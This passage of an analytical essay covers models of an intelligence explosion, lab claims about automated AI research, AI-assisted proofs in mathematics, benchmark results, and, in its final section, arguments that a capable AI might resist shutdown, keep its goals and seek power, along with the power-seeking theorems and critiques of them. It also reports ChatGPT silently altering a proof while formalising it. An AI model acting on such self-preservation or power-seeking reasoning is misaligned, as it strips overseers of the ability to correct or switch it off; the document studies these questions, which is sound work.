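2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it can design something better than itself.
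4. Its successor can do the same, and so can every machine after that.
5. So machine intelligence will explode.

An intelligence explosion doesn't follow from Good's premise that each machine could design a better one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote his claim that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, and point out that there may not be one if ideas become harder to find or a bottleneck holds research up. Suppose the first new machine is 10% better than its designer, the next is 5% better than that, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than 22% better than the original.

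Good also had to assume that each improvement would speed up research by more than it made the next one harder to find. His argument depends mostly on this premise. Someone could grant that machines will take over AI research completely and still deny that progress would accelerate, because the machines might run into diminishing returns just as people do.

### The standard growth model

The economist Charles Jones published a model of research and growth in 1995 that most work on self-improving AI adapts. Applied to software, it gives the growth rate as

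g = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

- g is the growth rate of software efficiency.
- A is software efficiency, the amount of useful work that software gets out of a given amount of computation.
- R is research effort.
- λ is how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work.
- β is how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.
- δ is a constant that sets the units.

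While people do all the research, A^(−β) keeps shrinking, so a laboratory can maintain its pace only by hiring more and more researchers. Once AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research. R then grows in proportion to A, and g becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

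The returns parameter, r, is λ divided by β. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

To see how much r affects the pace of progress, suppose that each doubling of software efficiency doubles the speed of research, that nobody duplicates work (λ = 1), and that the first doubling of cumulative effort takes four months. The next one requires twice as much research, but software efficiency has by then doubled r times, so research goes 2^r times as fast. The next doubling therefore takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the one before.

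| r | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings | Gain in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 2.6, 2.3 | 23 months | 4,096 times |
| 1.0 | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 40 months | 1,024 times |
| 0.7 | 4.0, 4.9, 6.1, 7.5, 9.2 | 121 months | 128 times |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would take about 31 months in total. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last. Progress continues, but ten doublings take a decade.

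No real process would reach infinity in month 31. At r = 1.2 the thirtieth doubling would take about two days and the fiftieth about three hours, which is too short for many experiments. Software efficiency also has a ceiling. If a program needs 10¹⁵ operations to do a job, researchers can halve that number only about fifty times before reaching a single operation. Some parts of the software would hit their limits much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already achieves half the possible efficiency and so can improve at most twofold.

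Genewein and colleagues expect such limits to make growth follow an S-curve, speeding up for a while and then leveling off. A value of r above 1 therefore implies a burst of accelerating progress, but the equation doesn't predict how far the burst would go.

A value below 1 also doesn't imply stagnation, because the model holds hardware fixed to isolate the effect of software. In practice, companies keep buying more and better chips. Effective compute combines hardware and software gains. According to Genewein and colleagues, computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together these multiply effective compute by about 11 each year, which they round down to 10. If that lasted a decade, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold. They estimate that even if spending stopped growing, the cost of a given AI job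 would fall at least fourfold each year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost under $1,000 in ten years.

### Estimates of the returns parameter

Researchers estimate r from the history of software. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) calculates that the efficiency of AI models has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07.

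Others have estimated r using different kinds of software. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) puts r between 1 and 4. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates it for computer vision and language models. Tadepalli compares these figures with his own and two more, from Ege Erdil and colleagues and from Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden.

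| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | none given | 1 to 4 |

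Four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1, so they don't establish whether progress would accelerate. Ho and Whitfill themselves say that work on the question has so far used flawed data and models.

Laboratories rarely publish their rate of algorithmic progress, so outsiders usually infer it by measuring how much models have improved and subtracting the part that larger training runs explain. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, the lowest estimate would give an r of about 0.5 and the highest about 2.7. Research effort is also hard to measure. Tadepalli counts staff, but laboratories have been buying computing power for experiments at least as fast as they have been hiring, and any estimate of r that leaves out a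 faster-growing input will be too high.

The standard model also treats research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that enough first-year computer-science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency determines how much work AI systems do on the research tasks they can already perform, while capability determines what share of the tasks they can perform.

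An intelligence explosion needs improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improved, the tasks that still required people would slow overall progress. With improvements in capability alone, a fixed stock of chips would be spread over more and more tasks without doing more work in total. Tadepalli derives a returns parameter for each kind of progress and finds that both must be above 1.

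His estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table. For capability he gets 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. He bases this on the lengths of 96 test tasks and on how quickly AI models have progressed to longer ones. He assumes that a model can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and that long tasks become rarer in a regular way. Each doubling of the length a model can handle then automates about 60% of the research that still needs people. This seems generous to me. Fixing a program and deciding which project to abandon can each take an hour, but a model may be much better at one than the other.

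Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and both parameters exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on which inputs he considered plausible. A more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker parameter in 80% of simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of efficiency would therefore help forecasters most, though the model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

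### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million artificial researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. This depends on how easily thinking can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by designing them better or choosing them more carefully. If it is below 1, extra thinking helps less and less until the laboratory gets more chips.

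Whitfill and Wu show that an elasticity below 1 would almost rule out an explosion driven by software alone. It could then happen only if new ideas became easier to find as the field advanced, and in that case human researchers could have caused one without help from AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries during those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Firms that respond so strongly to prices can presumably swap one input for the other easily, and the estimate was 2.58. But models also grew, so an experiment on a model of the latest size became more expensive even though computing power was cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible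 in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that no amount of thinking can replace an experiment.

The disagreement depends on whether useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest models. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs cheaper in the past, so both could keep speeding up. This answer works only if small experiments are enough. Otherwise, better algorithms don't help, because an advance that halves the cost of an experiment also lets the laboratory train a more powerful model, and the next experiment has to be nearly as large as that model. AI researchers could avoid this problem by getting steadily better at predicting the behaviour of large models from small ones.

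The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year. They also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed, from one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went into experiments (cited by Cunningham and colleagues). A wrong ratio would do no harm if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

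Training may need more chips as well. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much algorithmic progress mainly benefits large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals *T* times the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. If *T* stays at 1,000, raising *A* from 100 to 1,000 makes the model ten times as capable, but improving the algorithms further has no effect without more hardware.

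### Harder research, data and money

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that defenders of the intelligence explosion hypothesis have given too little evidence that growth in intelligence would keep accelerating for long enough. He expects ideas to get harder to find, the slowest part of the process to hold back the rest, and hardware to run into physical limits. He also argues that intelligence tends to grow more slowly than the resources put into it.

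The growth models already include the first of these difficulties, as β. Research could get harder and still leave r above 1, so a critic has to show more than that it gets harder. Genewein and colleagues illustrate the scale with Moore's law, the long-running trend toward more powerful chips, which now takes about 18 times as many researchers to sustain as it did in the 1970s. Human researchers take years to train, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial ones at the same cost after about fifteen months. They concede that the comparison covers only the thinking in research, because artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data.

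I think Thorstad's objections are stronger against growth that continues through dozens of doublings than against a short burst. But a short burst could matter a great deal, since ten doublings would multiply software efficiency about a thousandfold. To rule one out, a critic would have to show that the limits are close, and Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows where those limits are. They also discuss several other obstacles, each with a possible remedy.

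**Data.** Models need new text faster than people write it. Earlier models can improve their answers by searching, and training new models on those answers could fill part of the gap, at least where a program can check them. Agents can also learn from simulations.

**Money and materials.** Each larger generation of models needs more investment, electricity and chips, and moving data between chips can take up a growing share of the time. Income from AI products could pay for the expansion, while more efficient software reduces the need for it. If that income bought enough chips, progress might accelerate even with r below 1, because better models would earn more money to spend on computing power. So far, outside investors have supplied most of what the laboratories spend, as Cunningham and colleagues note, so the expansion also depends on investors' expectations.

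Faster thinking can't speed up the construction of a chip factory, and simulations can replace only some physical experiments. AI software research depends less on physical work than most sciences do, but training runs still take time, and may take longer as models grow.

Accidents or public opposition could lead governments to deliberately slow AI development. Local resistance helped stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite from *The Economist*. Competition between companies and between countries discourages a slowdown.

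### What the laboratories have measured

Most of the figures on automated AI research come from companies describing their own work. Anthropic says that its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code for its products and research, and that each engineer added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But progress does not necessarily increase in proportion to the amount of code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that reviewing code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, because people still do it.

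Anthropic also tried to measure automation across its research as a whole. Its R&D Automation Index divides the work of building models into 378 categories, weights each by the staff time it takes and rates how far AI has taken it over. When it introduced the index in September 2026, Anthropic said the share of work Claude "leads", under human supervision, had risen from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude models made the ratings, and Tadepalli notes that Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the list of tasks or redo the ratings.

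Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. The two findings are compatible because, by Amdahl's law, if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 35% faster. Claude presumably helps with the other 74% too, but that work would also have to go much faster for the overall pace to double.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that on tasks of four to eight hours, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful attempts. Two months earlier, OpenAI had said that the share of its research computing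 used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. That growth shows how much the company values these models, but doesn't measure how much they speed up its research.

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them academic economists, used such figures to check whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They assumed that r is about 1 and that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a gain that would raise the score by about seven points. To keep the loop going without more people or chips, those seven points would have to roughly triple research effort as well, which is about 15% more for each point.

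They then estimated the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

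Even 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the benefit, and labour is only one of the inputs to research. But the figure is an average over a period in which AI went from giving little or no help to giving a good deal, so the most recent points may have been worth more. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. Tadepalli's results are consistent with this, because he asks what would happen if past trends continued until AI could do nearly all the research, while they ask what today's systems can already sustain.

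The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall, since its curves have not begun to flatten. The lack of flattening is weak evidence, because the early part of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth.

Any acceleration in progress might be limited to some fields. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest at work that a program can check, such as making code run faster, which is also the work that feeds back most directly into AI development. The acceleration could stall if other parts of the research didn't keep up. For example, if two stages of training cost the same and AI made one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost would fall by only about half. The acceleration could also continue for some time in programming and mathematics without making AI much better at running a business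 or treating patients.

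## Measured abilities of current general systems

The clearest evidence that general AI systems have surpassed people comes from mathematics. But news reports often don't distinguish between an announcement, a computer check of a proof and a review by other mathematicians, which are different kinds of support. By December 2026, computer checks had confirmed AI-assisted solutions to two of the most famous open problems, but mathematicians had not finished reviewing either proof.

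### From test questions to open problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems that Epoch AI published in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set, with 43 problems in Tier 4. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected tier and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch now considers the tier too easy to distinguish between the best models.

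Somebody already knew the answer to each of these problems, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a machine can go beyond what people collectively know. To show that, it would have to solve problems nobody has solved. A perfect score does suggest a breadth that few mathematicians could match.

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had only found solutions that were already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had marked them "open" because he didn't know of any solution.

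Seven months later, an unreleased OpenAI model did settle an Erdős problem by disproving his unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August 2026, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, so even if the proofs are correct, they may owe more to people than the announcement suggested.

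### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, or "blow up", after a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can. Its model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars.

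OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. A small program called the kernel uses fixed logical rules to check that every step of a Lean proof follows from basic axioms, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

However, the kernel checks only the Lean proof, and the argument in an accompanying paper may be different. For example, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a deliberately wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the expression equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the result because the theorem was true, but the original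 proof was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in OpenAI's paper needs four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that Lean supports the theorem, but they argue that the written proof still needs ordinary peer review. Head Topics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that mathematicians think the proof looks correct but haven't fully vetted it.

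It is also unclear how much of the idea came from the model. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the problem with AI tools. Buckmaster said that OpenAI reached its answer using the approach he and Alpöge had been following. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. The dispute matters to anyone using the result to judge how well AI can find an approach on its own, though it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

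On 6 October, OpenAI published another 722 manuscripts, covering 372 groups of related results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems, though OpenAI published only results it considered significant. It did not publish the failed attempts, which would have shown what kinds of problem the model still can't solve.

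The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and corrected 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant and found that only one had a Lean verification. Across the whole collection, about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but also expects errors, some possibly serious, among the proofs that Lean hasn't checked.

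Some of the writing is also very poor. ACS Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown away the paper on one of his favourite problems. Even so, 42% of 372 is more than 150, and no individual mathematician could produce that many new results across so many fields in a few months.

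### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a formula from Carl Friedrich Gauss estimates about 78,627, an error of about 129. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. If they do, the error in Gauss's formula grows about as slowly as possible.

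On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he developed with Claude. He chose a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says they worked on it for about six weeks. Alpöge published a four-page note but no conventional paper, and the proof itself is about 17 million lines of Lean.

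Eight days earlier, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises:

- Does the formal statement mean the same as the ordinary one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

He noted that nobody had yet run these tests on many of OpenAI's October results. For the Riemann proof, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, answered all four within a day. Two tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these checkers have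 been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

These outside checks matter because Anthropic had sold its shares to the public the day before Alpöge's announcement and had much to gain from impressive news. The checks make an error in the proof very unlikely. But the joint certificate covers only the original hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims to have proved the generalised version, which applies to a wider family of functions.

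The Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, has not decided whether Alpöge should receive it. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance. A shorter version may help. Datta writes in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026) that one team cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original.

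People had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Few had expected a machine-assisted proof so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date. Superforecasters, people with excellent prediction records, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

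Yates (2026) argues in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that AI has overtaken people in mathematics. That seems right for proving precisely stated theorems, at least when a company can spend heavily on computing power. It is less clear for choosing worthwhile questions or explaining the answers. The Riemann proof came from a person and a machine working together, which is one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence. But most of OpenAI's October results took only one prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres cites, so expert guidance isn't always necessary.

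Mathematics also suits machines unusually well because a program can check the results, as in Go. Understanding AI raises the possibility that systems able to solve the hardest mathematical problems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Long tasks, new games and open-ended research

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress on practical work by time horizon, the length of task that a model is estimated to complete half the time. A task's length is the time skilled people take to do it, and most of the tasks are in software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from 2025. A later correction lowered some recent figures by up to a fifth. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks can't reliably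 measure anything longer.

A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, so it can't necessarily replace a person for two working days. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months. At that pace, it would take about 14 months to grow from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, so the large gap in reliability may amount to only that much delay.

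ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built it from small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The best AI score was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare models and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model works from.

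The lower figure is fairer for comparing companies' models, while the higher one shows what a model can do with better supporting software. People use their own memories when they play, so it seems reasonable to give a machine something similar, as long as nobody tailored it to these games. By either figure, the best systems went from almost complete failure to most of the available score in six months.

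Current general systems do much worse when success is hard to define. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases are a very small sample, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way, which might have made them harder to please. Still, the result fits what Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem, since an agent can test whether its code runs but not whether its experiment was worth doing.

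### Whether trained people are near the limit

People might already be so close to the best possible performance at some tasks that no machine could do much better. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and made two predictions to test it. They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

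Hackenburg and colleagues, from AISI and the University of Oxford, compared AI with trained persuaders in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026). The AI systems were better than debate champions at changing people's minds, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The use of real money makes the second comparison stronger, since people may tell a researcher they agree without being willing to act on it.

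These results don't quite refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. Donating costs money, but people who give to a cause they care about aren't necessarily acting against their own interests. A direct test would require persuading people to do something clearly bad for them, which would be hard to do ethically. The results are stronger evidence against the reasoning behind the prediction. If professional canvassers had been near the limit of human persuadability, no machine could have raised almost three times as much.

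The evidence on forecasting is older and more favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark in which people and models estimate the probabilities of future events. The institute grades forecasts by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101. The institute projected from the trend that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028.

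That comparison is more than a year old, so it can't show that people are still ahead. Even if models have caught up, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would still hold, because they said only that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better. To prove them wrong, a model would have to clearly beat a team of trained forecasters using simple tools, on political questions whose answers nobody knew when the forecasts were made.

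## Why a more capable machine might resist control

A machine could surpass people at mathematics and persuasion and still do whatever they told it, but experts disagree about whether a superintelligence would obey. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes two camps that expect superintelligence soon and expect it to be overwhelmingly powerful. One camp thinks whoever builds it first could use it to dominate the world, while the other thinks its builders would lose control of it. People who expect a loss of control assume that the machine would have a goal and that people could get in the way. They don't need to assume that it would hate anyone or have a survival instinct.

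### Goals and the means to them

Their argument combines two ideas. The first, which Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent's intelligence is independent of its final goals, the things it seeks for their own sake. A chess program rewritten to lose as quickly as possible could plan as well as one that plays to win. The thesis implies that high intelligence doesn't guarantee a good goal, but not that every goal is equally likely.

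The other idea is that some things help with almost any final goal, so very different agents would seek them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this in 2008, and Bostrom did in 2012. Staying switched on is the obvious example because, as the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Keeping the same goal is another. A machine that makes as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop anyone from changing it into one that makes as few as possible, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. Money, energy, computing power and information are also useful for most purposes.

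The full argument runs as follows.

1. Somebody builds a machine that plans well and pursues a final goal over a long period.
2. Its intelligence does not guarantee that people would approve of the goal.
3. Its developers can't be sure before they release it that they have given it the right goal.
4. Whatever the goal is, the machine will probably achieve more of it by staying on, keeping the goal and gaining resources.
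5. The machine works this out and acts on it.
6. People who try to correct it, switch it off or keep resources for themselves are then obstacles, so it resists them.

The fifth step requires more than skill. In its essay *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, gives the chess program Stockfish as an example of a system that pursues a goal relentlessly. Stockfish changes its plans to get around any obstacle on the board and never goes easy on an opponent. But it does nothing to stop its user from closing the program, because its plans consist only of chess moves. A machine can resist shutdown only if it can make plans about a world that includes itself and its off switch.

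Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that writers often fail to distinguish three claims: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that agents will therefore seek power, and that they will seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The case for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but most of the arguments support only the first.

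### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the fourth step into mathematics. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and always follows the best possible plan. They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

- *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect in total if it starts from *s*.
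- *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which they subtract because the agent is already there.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a reward keeps of its value for each step of delay.
- The average covers many possible sets of rewards, because nobody knows which set the agent will have.

Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. If the agent can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

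An agent that cares only about the long run might be able to settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so the best plan avoids it in the other 18. With a thousand states, the best plan avoids shutdown in 99.9% of assignments. Turner and colleagues' main results are more general. If a larger set of options contains a copy of a smaller one, then for any starting rewards, keeping the larger set open is best under at least as many ways of shuffling those rewards as keeping the smaller set open. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is the best plan under most sets of rewards, although few of these resemble the game's usual score.

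The proofs assume that the agent always knows what state it is in and acts perfectly, which is rarely true of a real system. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), relaxes the second assumption with a theorem that covers agents whose behaviour is nearly optimal. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also acknowledge that shuffles are not equally likely in practice, since developers try to choose good rewards.

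Thorstad thinks this last point undermines the whole approach. Suppose a man puts a value of 1 on helping an old lady across the street and −100 on robbing her. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most shuffles of his values would favour some crime, yet he would be no more likely to commit one. Likewise, most shuffles of a machine's rewards may favour avoiding shutdown, but that is little evidence about how a machine will behave if its developers trained it to accept shutdown.

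Thorstad also shows how easily the count can change. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the machine can never leave and where it might count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it offers more options than the outside world, so by the same theorem most sets of rewards favour going there. If this worked on real machines, developers would have an easy remedy for resistance to shutdown. If a real machine would instead treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the original argument was also wrong to predict its behaviour from the number of states.

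The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raises a different problem, which Thorstad summarises. Gallow agrees that agents with unknown goals may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering people could reduce a machine's options by leaving it with fewer agents to deal with.

### When power is worth seeking

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to both critics with a more general version of the argument. He imagines an agent with random goals that maximises the average value of its results. On his simplest definition, an agent gains power if it can bring about everything it could before and something else. He proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the option that gives it more power in this sense. If the extra power helps with every possible goal, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept at least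 a small risk to get it. Survival roughly fits the simple definition, because a machine that stays on can still choose to do nothing.

But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and then power may not predict what an agent will choose. Suppose an agent has two options and there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it give one outcome a 25% chance and leaves the rest with about 8% each. An agent that likes nine of the outcomes and dreads one prefers the first option, which guarantees a good result. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, because a 25% chance is better than one in nine. Tarsney proves that, for this reason, no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do.

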